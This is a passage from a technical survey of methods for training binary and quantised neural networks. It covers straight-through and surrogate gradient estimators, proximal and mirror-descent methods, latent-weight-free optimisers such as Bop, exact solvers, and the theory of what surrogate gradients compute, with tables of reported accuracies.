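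They also suggest why this loss should harm accuracy on new data in particular. A large network can memorise its training examples even if their activations look unrelated. But if a new image appears equally related to every training image, learning from those images changes the network's answer regardless of the new image's category. Their argument uses the tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn, and applies mainly to early training.

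All this evidence comes from one easy dataset and one type of network. Blumenfeld and colleagues argue that the same limit holds for plain convolutional networks, but they didn't train any. They also left out batch normalisation, which nearly all deep binary networks use.

### What shortcuts and training change

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analysed random networks and found that shortcuts make the correlation between two inputs approach its final value much more slowly as depth increases. In tanh networks with shortcuts, the distance to that value shrinks as a power of depth instead of exponentially. Their networks had neither convolutions nor batch normalisation, and they did not study sign activations.

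The arcsin map gives an idea of what happens with sign activations. Suppose that every layer adds a random sign layer's output to the running signal, as in Bi-Real Net, and that each addition has the same variance as the original input. After l layers the running signal has l + 1 equal parts, and the next layer changes the correlation to

C′ = [(l + 1) · C + (2/π) arcsin C] / (l + 2).

With shortcuts, a pair that starts with a correlation of 0.99 is at 0.81 after four layers and 0.66 after ten, compared with 0.35 and 0.02 without them. A pair that starts at 0.5 is at 0.24 after ten layers, so the two pairs remain easy to tell apart. Near C = 0, each layer now removes a smaller fraction of the correlation than the one before, because that layer's output is a smaller part of the total. Even with shortcuts, the network magnifies small differences. A difference of 0.01 grows to 0.05 in the first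 layer.

Training can change how signals propagate further, because the map holds only for random weights. Stamatescu and colleagues point out that random networks with binary weights and activations are always chaotic, but that trained ones transmit signals differently, and more so as training continues. The magnification depends on how many units have sums close to zero. With random weights, the sums follow a bell curve that is highest at zero, so there are always many such units. Training can push the sums away from zero for the inputs that matter, so that small changes to those inputs flip fewer units. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether a trained binary network is fragile, because the infinite slope at C = 1 does not prove that it is.

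The depth limit is more of a practical obstacle because it applies at the start of training, before the weights have changed. One way around it is to initialise the binary network with weights from a trained full-precision network, as Liu and colleagues did for Bi-Real Net, rather than with random ones.

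## 2017 to 2026: other ways to train without a derivative

Many researchers found the straight-through estimator too crude and proposed alternatives. Some used a surrogate derivative that matches the step function more closely, some derived new update rules from optimisation theory, and some dropped the latent weights. Most of these methods outperformed the plain estimator in the papers that introduced them, but the margins are often small and depend on how carefully each group tuned that baseline.

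### Surrogates with other shapes

The identity has a slope of 1 everywhere, whereas the sign function changes only at zero. Designers therefore tried surrogate slopes concentrated near zero, such as Bi-Real Net's triangle, the slope of a sigmoid, or the slope of a tanh curve that gets steeper during training.

*Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants* (Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini) derives most of these shapes by adding random noise to the input of a step from 0 to 1. The average output is then a smooth curve whose slope is the probability density of the noise. Uniform noise gives the clipped straight-through estimator, triangular noise gives the triangle, and logistic noise gives the slope of the logistic function.

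They then tested whether the shape of the noise matters by training an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of noise of comparable width. The network had ternary weights and activations in all but the last layer. With ordinary rounding in the forward pass, all four shapes reached about 86% accuracy. Picking the quantised values at random lowered this to about 82%, and uniform noise did slightly worse than the other shapes only in this case.

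Annealing shrinks the noise to zero during training, gradually turning a smooth network into a quantised one. Spallanzani and colleagues proved that the smooth network's activations approach the quantised ones if the noise shrinks fast enough in the layers nearest the input. A later layer's activation function can become steep only once the error from earlier layers is small, because a steep function magnifies that error. Schedules that left the early layers smooth for longest did badly in their tests. The best annealing schedule only roughly matched the fixed surrogates. That schedule removed the last of the noise by epoch 350, after which only the final layer received gradients, so the other layers gained nothing when the learning rate dropped at epoch 400.

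Spiking neural networks have the same zero derivative, because their units send a brief pulse whenever their accumulated input crosses a threshold. Zenke and Vogels (*The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function in Spiking Neural Networks*, 2021) found that training works with many surrogate shapes but is sensitive to the surrogate's scale. Back-propagation in these networks multiplies slopes across time steps as well as layers. Over 20 steps, a slope of 0.8 shrinks the gradient to about 1% of its original size, and a slope of 1.25 multiplies it by about 87. Bi-Real Net's most effective single change also corrected the scale of its gradients.

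Le, Høier and colleagues, in *AdaSTE*, make the surrogate depend on the gradient as well as on the latent weight. They replace the missing derivative of the sign function with a finite difference: they move the latent weight a long way in the direction the gradient favours and check whether its sign changes. If it does, the weight gets a normal straight-through step. If no move in that direction could change the sign, the weight stays where it is. For latent weights between −2 and 2, the basic rule is

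w ← w − η · g if g and w have the same sign, and w ← w otherwise,

where g is the gradient with respect to the binary weight. For larger latent weights, the step shrinks in proportion to 1/|w|.

Suppose a latent weight is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. A gradient of 0.4 lowers the weight to 0.86 under both the plain estimator and AdaSTE. A gradient of −0.4 would raise it to 0.94 under the plain estimator, but AdaSTE leaves it at 0.9. Latent weights can therefore move towards a sign flip but not further away from one.

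### Why the shape of a weight surrogate hardly matters

For weights, most custom surrogates do nearly the same thing as the plain straight-through estimator. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues proved this for a large class of them in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024).

Let s(w) be the surrogate's slope at latent weight w. Gradient descent then follows

w ← w − η · g · s(w).

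The gradient g depends only on the quantised weights, so as long as no weight crosses a threshold, s(w) changes only how fast the latent weight moves. One can absorb this by measuring the latent weight on a stretched scale. For binary weights, the scale is

M(w) = ∫₀ʷ du / s(u).

A small step of length η · g · s(w) on the original scale has length η · g on the stretched one, which is the straight-through step. Since M(0) = 0, both versions of the weight reach the threshold and flip at the same time.

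When the surrogate is the slope of tanh, M(w) = w/2 + sinh(2w)/4, which maps latent weights of 0.1, 1 and 2 to 0.10, 1.41 and 7.82. Starting a weight at 2 with the tanh surrogate is therefore like starting it at 7.82 with the plain estimator. The surrogate makes large latent weights harder to flip and hardly affects small ones, and a different initialisation would do the same.

With more than two levels, the learning rate also needs a constant correction so that the stretched scale keeps the spacing between thresholds. Adam needs no correction, because s(w) hardly changes over a few small steps and so cancels when Adam divides by the size of recent gradients.

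The proof requires the surrogate's slope to be positive everywhere, stay above some minimum and vary smoothly. With more than two levels, the slope must also have the same shape between each pair of thresholds. The learning rate must be small, because each step adds a mismatch proportional to the square of the learning rate. Clipped surrogates don't meet the positive-slope condition, because their slope is zero outside a range, but a clipped straight-through estimator with a suitable range can imitate them.

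The theorem does not cover activations. A change of scale can absorb the surrogate's slope for a latent weight, because the weight carries over from one step to the next. A unit's sum is computed anew for each input, and the slope there also rescales the gradients of all earlier layers. The theorem is therefore consistent with the benefit Bi-Real Net got from a triangular surrogate for its activations. It also does not cover AdaSTE, whose slope depends on the gradient.

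Schoenbauer and colleagues tested the result with 2-bit weights and full-precision activations. They trained pairs of networks, one with a tanh-based surrogate and one with the plain estimator, and counted how many quantised weights matched after training. For comparison, they also changed the learning rate of the first network by 1%.

| Difference between the two networks | MNIST, gradient descent | ImageNet, gradient descent | MNIST, Adam | ImageNet, Adam |
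|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with any corrections the theory requires | 98.3% | 68.9% | 94.4% | 72.2% |
| Surrogate, without corrections | 96.5% | 67.5% | not needed | not needed |
| Learning rate 1% higher | 98.7% | 75.6% | 95.4% | 76.3% |

On MNIST, changing the surrogate mattered about as much as a tiny change in the learning rate. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence that the two networks follow the same path, because almost a third of the weights differed, the correction barely helped, and the networks had shared the first 10% of their training. Their accuracy was still similar. The plain estimator reached 69.8% with gradient descent and 70.0% with Adam, against 68.8% and 69.4% for the custom surrogate.

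Many papers reported gains from new surrogates, but Schoenbauer and colleagues point out that nearly all of them also changed something else, such as the quantiser or the training schedule. A new surrogate may also have had the same effect as a better initialisation or learning rate. They interpret surrogates that get steeper during training in this way, because each time the surrogate steepens, it pushes most latent weights away from zero on the stretched scale, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

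### Binary weights as a constraint

Another group of methods starts from the problem itself, which is to minimise the loss subject to the constraint that every weight is −1 or +1. Bai, Wang and Liberty (2018), in *ProxQuant*, use two simple loss functions to show what can go wrong with BinaryConnect:

f(x) = |x + 0.5| − 0.5 and h(x) = |x − 0.5| − 0.5.

The best binary value is −1 for f and +1 for h, but both functions have slope −1 at x = −1 and slope +1 at x = +1. BinaryConnect computes gradients only at these two points, so it behaves identically on both functions and must fail on at least one. It settles on neither value. The gradient pushes the latent weight down when it is positive and up when it is negative, so the binary weight keeps flipping.

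Bai and colleagues proved that a setting of the binary weights is stable under BinaryConnect only if every nonzero gradient pushes its latent weight further from zero. Such a setting may not exist. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the signs of the weights did not settle.

ProxQuant instead computes the gradient at real-valued weights and pulls them gradually towards −1 and +1. Each step has two parts:

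1. Take an ordinary gradient step, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w.
2. Move each weight towards the nearer of −1 and +1 by ηλ, stopping if it gets there.

The second part, called a proximal step, balances staying close to the current weight against lowering a penalty, here the distance to the nearest allowed value. The penalty's strength λ starts small and grows steadily, so training begins almost as in full precision and ends with binary weights. For example, with a learning rate η of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.4, a weight of 0.3 first drops to 0.26. If ηλ is 0.05, the proximal step then raises it to 0.31. On the two example functions, the slope at a starting weight of 0.2 is +1 for f and −1 for h, so the weight moves in the right direction both times.

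The advantage was small on real image-classification networks. Starting from the same trained full-precision networks, ProxQuant had CIFAR-10 errors of 9.35% with ResNet-20 and 7.70% with ResNet-56, compared with 9.54% and 7.97% for BinaryConnect. The difference was much larger for a recurrent language model. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, was 288.5 with ProxQuant and 372.2 with BinaryConnect, though both were far worse than the 88.5 achieved in full precision. Giving each row of weights its own scale factor reduced perplexity to 104.7 with the straight-through estimator and 106.2 with ProxQuant, so the choice of quantiser mattered far more than the training method.

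**ProxConnect.** *Demystifying and Generalizing BinaryConnect* (Dockhorn, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows that these methods differ only in where they compute the gradient and which weights they update.

| Method | Computes the gradient at | Applies the step to |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryConnect | Quantised weights | Latent weights |
| ProxQuant | Partly quantised weights | Partly quantised weights |
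| Reversed BinaryConnect | Latent weights | Quantised weights |
| Post-training quantisation | Latent weights | Latent weights |

ProxQuant needs a soft quantiser, because with a hard one its small steps would round back to where they started. ProxConnect combines a soft quantiser with BinaryConnect's latent weights. In the notation of a follow-up paper, *Understanding Neural Network Binarization with Forward and Backward Proximal Quantizers* (2024), the quantiser has a parameter μ that equals 1 plus the sum of all earlier learning rates. One possible quantiser is

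P(w) = (w + μ · sign(w)) / (1 + μ).

It maps a latent weight of 0.2 to 0.6 when μ is 1 and to 0.92 when μ is 9. As μ grows, it approaches the sign function. BinaryConnect is the special case that uses the sign function from the start.

Earlier methods had also sharpened their quantisers during training, but ProxQuant's convergence proof assumed a fixed one. In ProxConnect, the sharpening follows from the theory, which treats the method as a known algorithm (generalised conditional gradient) applied to a smoothed version of the problem. Dockhorn and colleagues use this theory to correct another of ProxQuant's examples, in which a method like BinaryConnect oscillates forever on the loss w²/2. The method oscillates with a fixed soft quantiser, but it converges to 0 if the quantiser sharpens and the learning rates shrink. This convergence is of limited use for a binary network because 0 is not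 an allowed value.

They also compared the methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs with binary weights.

| Network and starting weights | BinaryConnect | ProxQuant | ProxConnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, trained | 90.31% | 89.94% | 90.31% |
| ResNet-20, random | 87.51% | 81.59% | 89.92% |
| ResNet-56, trained | 92.22% | 92.33% | 92.65% |
| ResNet-56, random | 89.79% | 86.13% | 91.26% |

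ProxQuant's small advantage over BinaryConnect disappeared on ResNet-20, and ProxQuant was clearly worse when training started from random weights. ProxConnect beat BinaryConnect by 1.5 to 2.4 points from random weights, but it had an extra setting that Dockhorn and colleagues tuned for the best result. On ImageNet the difference was negligible. ResNet-18 reached 63.9% with ProxConnect and 63.8% with BinaryConnect from random weights, and BinaryConnect was ahead by 0.1 points from trained weights.

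With ternary weights and random starting weights, BinaryConnect reached only 27.1% accuracy on ResNet-20, against 84.1% for ProxConnect. The grid is probably the reason. Its only values are −1, 0 and +1, with no scale factor, so every latent weight smaller than 0.5 in magnitude rounds to zero, and most weights start out much smaller than that. Straight-through training with learned scale factors gives good ternary networks. Bai and colleagues cite one with 91.13% accuracy on the same architecture.

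**Mirror descent** dates from the early 1980s and gives a partial justification for the straight-through estimator. Ajanthan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Mirror Descent View for Neural Network Quantization*, applied it to quantised networks. Each weight w is a function of a latent number v, for example

w = tanh(βv), v ← v − η · ∂L/∂w.

The chain rule would multiply the gradient by the slope of tanh. Mirror descent leaves this factor out, just as the straight-through estimator leaves out the slope of the quantiser. The method is still sound because leaving the factor out is equivalent to measuring distances between weights on a different scale. On that scale, moving a weight from 0.98 to 0.99 is 35 times as far as moving it from 0 to 0.01. β grows during training, which brings the tanh curve closer to the sign function.

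Ajanthan and colleagues proved that, for a convex loss, the error after t steps is at most proportional to √(B/t), where B is the largest value of β. The sign function corresponds to an infinite B, which makes the bound useless. The theory therefore supports the straight-through estimator with a smooth quantiser, but not with the hard quantiser that BinaryConnect uses. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

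Their experiments include a useful control that trains the same tanh network by ordinary gradient descent, with the slope left in. Across five combinations of network and dataset, leaving the slope out changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.0 percentage points. *Proximal Mean-field for Neural Network Quantization* (2018) describes a related method that handles any set of allowed values. It keeps one latent number per value, turns these numbers into probabilities, and sharpens the probabilities until one value dominates.

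The next table compares several methods on ResNet-18 with all weights binary and activations in full precision. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The first two columns of results come from Ajanthan and colleagues and the last two from Le and colleagues, who averaged five runs of each method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (first group) | CIFAR-100 (first group) | CIFAR-10 (second group) | CIFAR-100 (second group) |
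|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 76.3% | – | – |
| BinaryConnect | 91.6% | 72.1% | 91.9% | 68.7% |
| ProxQuant | 90.8% | 65.1% | – | – |
| Mirror descent (tanh) | 93.2% | 72.2% | 93.2% | 72.0% |
| AdaSTE, no annealing | – | – | 94.0% | 73.9% |
| AdaSTE, with annealing | – | – | 94.1% | 75.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the two groups' results for BinaryConnect differ by 3.5 points, more than most of the improvements that new methods report. AdaSTE beats the first group's baseline by 2.9 points and the second group's by 6.3. Mirror descent beats BinaryConnect by 3.3 points in one set of runs and by almost nothing in the other. AdaSTE's rule is as simple as BinaryConnect's, but Le and colleagues tested it only with full-precision activations and on small images.

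### Training without latent weights

In an ordinary binary network, the size of a latent weight has no effect on the output. In *Latent Weights Do Not Exist*, Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) conclude that this size is really inertia rather than part of a weight. It determines how much gradient signal is needed to flip the sign.

Helwegen and colleagues replaced the binary weights in a trained network with the latent ones, while keeping the activations binary. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, even after they recomputed the batch normalisation statistics. If the binary weights approximate the latent ones, as is more commonly believed, the change should have made the network more accurate.

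If training only needs to decide when to flip a weight, it can make that decision directly. Their optimiser, Bop, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient:

m ← (1 − γ) · m + γ · g.

It flips the weight if the average m has the same sign as the weight and an absolute value of at least τ, a threshold. A positive average means the loss would fall if the weight decreased, so it is a reason to flip a weight of +1 but not a weight of −1.

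Suppose γ is 0.1, τ is 0.2, the weight is +1 and m starts at zero. If the gradient is 0.4 at every step, m passes 0.2 on the seventh step and the weight flips. If the gradient alternates between 0.4 and −0.4, m never exceeds 0.04 and the weight stays put. (In practice both settings are far smaller, with γ around 0.0001 and τ around 0.00000001.)

Bop still stores a real number, m, for every weight. If the threshold τ is 0, the binary weight always has the opposite sign to m. Then −m behaves like a latent weight that takes gradient steps and shrinks by a fraction γ each time, which is gradient descent with weight decay. Bop adds the threshold, so a weak gradient never flips the weight, whereas it would flip a latent weight if it lasted long enough.

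The threshold seems to help. With τ set to 0, the network learned quickly at first, but its accuracy on held-out images became erratic and then got considerably worse. Bop also saves memory during training because it needs only one real number per weight, while latent weights need two with momentum and three with Adam.

On CIFAR-10, Bop reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for latent weights trained with a carefully tuned Adam. On ImageNet, Bop also scored higher than latent weights with BinaryNet (41.1% against 40.1%), XNOR-Net (45.9% against 44.2%) and Bi-Real Net (56.6% against 56.4%). However, Helwegen and colleagues took the ImageNet baselines from other papers, and Hubara and colleagues reported 41.8% for BinaryNet, which is higher than Bop's score. These results support the claim that latent weights are unnecessary, but they don't show that Bop trains better networks.

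The inertia view also has limits. XNOR-Net's scale factors are averages of the latent weights' sizes, so those sizes affect the network's output. *Improving Binary Neural Networks through Fully Utilizing Latent Weights* (2021) adds the latent weights to the network's computation during training, so that they help extract features from the input.

### Targets for hidden units and exact solvers

Madaline Rule II found targets for hidden units by flipping the units one at a time. Le and colleagues note that researchers in the early 1990s similarly trained networks with binary weights by disturbing individual units to find targets for each layer. Friesen and Domingos (2018), in *Deep Learning as a Mixed Convex-Combinatorial Optimization Problem*, returned to this idea for deep networks with hard thresholds. Once every hidden unit has a target, each unit can be trained separately, like a perceptron,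 so the hard part is choosing the targets.

They choose them with the gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's output, the target is t = −sign(g), the output that would lower the loss. The unit then gets a loss of its own, which depends on its sum z. One choice is

|g| · (1 − t · z) for z between −1 and +1,

with a constant value on either side of that range. Inside the range its slope is −t · |g| = g, and outside it is zero. This is exactly the clipped straight-through estimator. A smoother loss for each unit gives a sigmoid-like surrogate instead, so choosing a surrogate for an activation amounts to choosing how to penalise a unit that misses its target.

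All the methods so far can end up with poor weights, whereas an exact solver either finds the best setting or proves how far the current one is from the best. Trying every setting is feasible only for a few dozen weights. Even a local search that tests flipping each weight on its own needs one forward pass per weight for every move, which Bai and colleagues consider intractable for networks with millions of weights.

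Integer programming solvers do better by ruling out whole groups of settings at once. The solver takes the network as a set of constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each weight and another for the output of each hidden unit on each training example. The hidden-unit variables limit how large a problem the solver can handle. A layer of 16 units and 100 training images needs 1,600 of them, while one 4,096-unit layer of BinaryNet and MNIST's 60,000 training images would need 246 million. *Training Binarized Neural Networks Using MIP and CP* (Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) used up to ten MNIST images per digit. With so little data, its networks generalised better than ones trained by gradient descent.

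## 2018 to 2026: what the surrogate gradient computes

The straight-through estimator does not compute the gradient of the training loss, and what it computes is generally not the gradient of any function. Training with it still usually lowers the loss, and since 2018 several groups have tried to prove why. Their proofs replace the discontinuous training loss with a smoother function, such as an average over random noise in the network or over all possible inputs. Each proof relies on assumptions that do not hold in real training.

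### The gradient of a noisy network

Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020), in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks*, start from a network with random units. Each unit compares its sum a with a random number z and outputs

x = sign(a − z).

Let F(a) be the probability that z is no larger than a, which is also the probability that the unit outputs +1. If F is smooth, so is the expected loss, as with Bengio and colleagues' random units. If L(+1) and L(−1) are the losses that follow from the two outputs, its derivative is

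dE[L]/da = F′(a) · (L(+1) − L(−1)).

Averaging the derivatives of many random runs would not give this result. Each run's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so their average is zero too, while the derivative of the average loss is not (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026, *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*).

The straight-through rule avoids running the network with both outputs by guessing the difference from a slope. Suppose the unit happened to output x, and L′(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. The two possible outputs are 2 apart, so a straight line gives

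L(+1) − L(−1) ≈ 2 · L′(x),

and the estimated gradient is

g = 2F′(a) · L′(x).

This is ordinary back-propagation with 2F′(a) in place of the derivative of the sign function. As in Spallanzani and colleagues' derivation, the noise distribution determines the surrogate. For example, noise spread evenly between −1 and +1 has F′(a) = 1/2 inside that range and gives the clipped straight-through estimator. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adds that even a surrogate chosen by guesswork approximates the gradient of some noisy network, as long as its slope is the density of a noise distribution.

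The straight line is the only approximation here, so for a single unit all the bias comes from the curvature of the loss between −1 and +1. For example, if the loss is (x − 0.5)², the noise is uniform and a = 0.8, the unit outputs +1 with probability 0.9. The loss is 0.25 for +1 and 2.25 for −1, so the true gradient is ½ · (0.25 − 2.25) = −1. The straight-through estimate is 1 when the unit outputs +1 and −3 when it outputs −1, so its average is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−3) = 0.6, which has the wrong sign.

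Rewriting the same loss without x² removes the error. Since x² is 1 for both outputs, (x − 0.5)² equals 1.25 − x, whose derivative is −1 for either output, so the straight-through estimate is exactly right. Shekhovtsov and Yanush point out that any function of binary variables has an equivalent form in which no variable is squared, and that the estimator is unbiased for that form. The conversion is easy for the squared error of a linear layer but impractical for a whole network, because the converted loss can have up to 2^n terms for n units.

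Another way to reduce the bias is to use the slopes at both ends, as the 2023 estimator ReinMax does. In the example, L′(+1) + L′(−1) = 1 − 3 = −2, which is exactly L(+1) − L(−1), as it would be for any quadratic loss. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes the straight-through estimator as a first-order numerical approximation (Euler's method) and ReinMax as a second-order one. But ReinMax has to estimate both slopes from a single run, which makes it noisier. When Wang and Bui trained an autoencoder with discrete hidden variables, the standard deviation of ReinMax's estimates was 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators* (Hooper and Shekhovtsov, 2026) derives the estimators with the lowest variance for a given limit on bias.

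### Depth, width and missing noise

With several layers, the straight-through rule needs a linear approximation in each one. In the derivation given by *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020), flipping a unit shifts the input sum of each unit in the next layer by twice the connecting weight. The rule approximates the resulting change in that unit's probability of outputting +1 as F′(a) times the shift. This is accurate when the shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, but can be badly wrong when the shift is large. These errors add to the one from the loss itself, and nobody has derived a useful general bound on the total for a deep network.

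Wide layers reduce the surrogate gradient's bias because each unit has less influence on the next layer's sums. Shekhovtsov and Yanush show that with the usual initial weights, the curvature responsible for this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of binary units.

Shekhovtsov and Yanush tested this on an autoencoder that compresses text documents to 8, 64 or 256 bits. They compared the straight-through estimates with a nearly exact gradient, averaged over 1,000 samples of an unbiased estimator. With few bits, the straight-through estimates often pointed in the wrong direction, but they improved as the number of bits grew. With 8 and 64 bits, training with the straight-through estimator seemed to stall or even increase the loss. When they switched to an unbiased estimator after 1,000 epochs, the loss quickly fell. The biased straight-through estimator had apparently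 brought the weights close to a good solution but kept them slightly away from it.

Most binary networks have no noise, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply to them. Dropping the noise adds more bias, but Shekhovtsov and Yanush show that this extra bias shrinks as each unit's output becomes nearly certain. On CIFAR-10, their networks trained with noise and tested without it reached 89.5% to 89.7% accuracy across three noise distributions, about the same as BinaryNet's 89.85%. Averaging ten noisy runs at test time raised accuracy to between 90.0% and 90.6%. Training accuracy was close to 100% throughout, so the bias did not stop the networks from fitting their training data.

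Shekhovtsov and Yanush use the same model to give latent weights a meaning, in reply to Helwegen and colleagues' claim that latent weights do not exist. If a binary weight is random, its latent weight encodes the probability of each value. With uniform noise, a latent weight of 0.4 means the binary weight is +1 with probability 0.7. Updating and clipping the latent weight is then the same as taking a gradient step on the probability and keeping it between 0 and 1. For other noise distributions, the unclipped straight-through update is a form of mirror descent on the probabilities. Ajanthan and colleagues' mirror-descent theory did not support the hard values −1 and +1. This version does, but only if training samples the weights at every step, and most binary networks take the sign of the latent weight instead.

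### Descent averaged over all inputs

Averaging over a continuous range of inputs also makes the loss smooth for a network without noise. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, by Penghang Yin and colleagues, uses this average to study a small convolutional network. The network applies one filter w to each of m patches of the input, passes each result through a step function that outputs 0 or 1, and sums the outputs using weights v. Training adjusts both w and v, which are real-valued. The inputs are normally distributed, and a "teacher" network of the same shape, with weights w* and v*, supplies the target outputs.

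If θ is the angle between w and w*, the two filters give different outputs on a random patch with probability θ/π. Rotating w one degree towards w* therefore reduces this probability by 1/180, even though no individual output changes smoothly.

Yin and colleagues compared the gradient of the population loss (the average over all inputs) with the average surrogate gradient for the identity and two other surrogates. The ReLU surrogate has slope 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, and the clipped ReLU has slope 1 only between 0 and 1. With the identity, the inner product between the average surrogate gradient and the population gradient for w is

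sin θ · (v·v*)² / ((2π)^(3/2) · ‖w‖),

which is never negative. With the ReLU surrogate it is half as large. It is also never negative for the clipped ReLU. All three surrogates therefore point roughly the right way.

Near a minimum, the surrogate gradient must point the right way and also approach zero as the population gradient does. Otherwise, the steps will overshoot and raise the loss. The ReLU and clipped ReLU surrogates meet this requirement. Yin and colleagues proved that both lower the population loss at every step if the learning rate is small enough and the filter does not shrink to zero. The weights converge to a minimum or a saddle point, though not necessarily to the best minimum.

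The identity fails the test. Its average gradient for w is

(‖v‖² · w/‖w‖ − (v·v*) · w*) / √(2π),

where w* has length 1. For some teachers the population loss has a bad local minimum at which w points in exactly the opposite direction to w*. The expression above is generally not zero there, so training can't settle. At the correct solution, however, v equals v* and w points along w*, and the expression is zero. The theorem thus proves instability only at a minimum that training would do well to leave.

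The evidence that the identity also drives networks away from good minima is experimental. Yin and colleagues trained networks with quantised activations and full-precision weights, starting from trained full-precision networks. The table gives their accuracy on held-out images.

| Network and data | Activation bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2 | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
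| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

They then took the 4-bit ResNet-20 weights found with the ReLU and clipped ReLU surrogates and continued training with the identity surrogate instead. Even at a learning rate of 0.00001, the training loss rose considerably within 20 epochs. After further training at normal learning rates, the networks ended up much worse.

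The theory treats the ReLU and clipped ReLU surrogates alike, but at 2 bits their accuracy on ResNet-20 differs by 40 percentage points. Yin and colleagues also found that the ReLU surrogate was unstable at good minima in this setting. The choice of activation surrogate evidently matters far more in deep networks than the two-layer analysis suggests.

### From regression to classification, and to finite data

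*Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (Long, Yin and Xin, 2020) extended the analysis to classification and to activations with more than two levels. It allows any surrogate whose slope is zero for negative sums and between two positive limits for positive sums. If the weights stay bounded during training and do not end up in certain degenerate arrangements, they converge to values that classify every input correctly.

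The proof resembles the argument for the perceptron rule. A hidden unit assigned to a class learns from an input of that class only if the unit's sum is positive and the network has not yet classified the input by a sufficient margin. The update then adds a multiple of the input to the unit's weights, which lengthens that part of the weight vector. Since the weights are bounded, this growth must eventually stop, which can happen only when no errors remain.

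The inputs need not be normally distributed, but each class must lie in its own subspace, at right angles to all the others. Real images don't meet this condition, although Long and colleagues also saw convergence in simulations with smaller angles between the subspaces and some noise. The second layer is fixed in advance, with each hidden unit assigned to at most one class. Their condition on the surrogate's slope also excludes the clipped ReLU, which worked best in Yin and colleagues' deep networks.

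Both papers assume unlimited data. With a finite training set, the loss is piecewise constant again, and a step along the surrogate gradient is only approximately a descent step. In *Beyond Discreteness*, Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) asked how much data is enough. They studied a two-layer network in which the activations and the n filter weights are binary, while the output weights are fixed and known. Training uses latent weights, with the ReLU surrogate for activations and the identity for weights. The inputs are normally distributed, and a teacher network with binary weights generates the target outputs, so a perfect solution exists.

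They proved that on the order of n² examples are enough for the average of the weights over all training steps to converge to the teacher's weights. Guaranteeing that the weights themselves reach the teacher's exact values takes on the order of n⁴ examples in their proof. A filter covering 3 × 3 positions in 32 channels has n = 288 weights, so n² is about 83,000 and n⁴ about 6.9 billion, before constant factors. In experiments, n² matched the amount of data needed for the average to converge. The n⁴ figure is an upper limit, so less data may be enough in practice.

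If the answers contain random errors, the binary weights repeatedly reach the teacher's weights exactly but don't stay there. The weights from the final step may therefore be wrong even when training has found the right ones many times. Exact recovery is possible because each weight has only two options, so a rough estimate can round to the right one. In ordinary linear regression, noisy data usually make exact recovery impossible.

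Jeong and colleagues found that training failed on some inputs that were not normally distributed, and that normalising the inputs improved training. This is another reason to use batch normalisation in binary networks, besides keeping sums within the clipping range. Their theorem is about recovering a teacher's weights and does not bound the generalisation gap on other data. Ying addresses that gap with an approach based on stability.

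### Infinitely wide networks

The tangent kernel describes training in terms of the network's outputs instead of its weights. If a network's answer for image A is too low, a gradient step that raises it also changes the answer for image B, because the same weights produce both. The tangent kernel K(A, B) measures how strongly a correction to the answer for A changes the answer for B. It is the inner product of two gradients of the output with respect to all the weights, one computed for A and the other for B.

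In a very wide network with smooth activations and suitably scaled weights, the kernel hardly depends on the random initial weights and barely changes during training. One can therefore calculate what function the network will learn without training it. For squared error, the average prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the training targets, with coefficients that depend only on the kernel.

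Eilers, Memmesheimer and Goedeke (2024), in *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning*, asked what happens when the activation function approaches the sign function. They used a smooth S-shaped curve with an adjustable steepness s. When s is large, the slope of the curve is about s in a band of width about 1/s around zero, and almost zero elsewhere. The kernel for two inputs contains the average product of their slopes. There are two cases:

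- For two different inputs, both sums fall in the band with probability of about 1/s². The product of the slopes is then about s², so the average stays finite.
- For an input paired with itself, the sum falls in the band with probability of about 1/s. The product is again about s², so the average is about s and grows without limit.

With true gradients, each correction has an infinitely stronger effect on the training input than on any other input. The predicted function gives the right answer at every training point and zero everywhere else, so it is useless for predicting numbers at new inputs. Its sign can still be useful for classification, because as the predictions shrink towards zero, a weighted vote of the training labels determines their sign.

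A surrogate derivative fixes this by replacing one of the two slopes. The weights move along the surrogate gradient for A, but the output for B changes according to its true gradient. The product therefore contains one steep slope of about s and one moderate surrogate slope. Even when A and B are the same input, the steep slope applies with a probability of only about 1/s, so the average stays finite. The surrogate lets the network learn something about the inputs between its training points, and the surrogate's shape helps determine what the network learns there.

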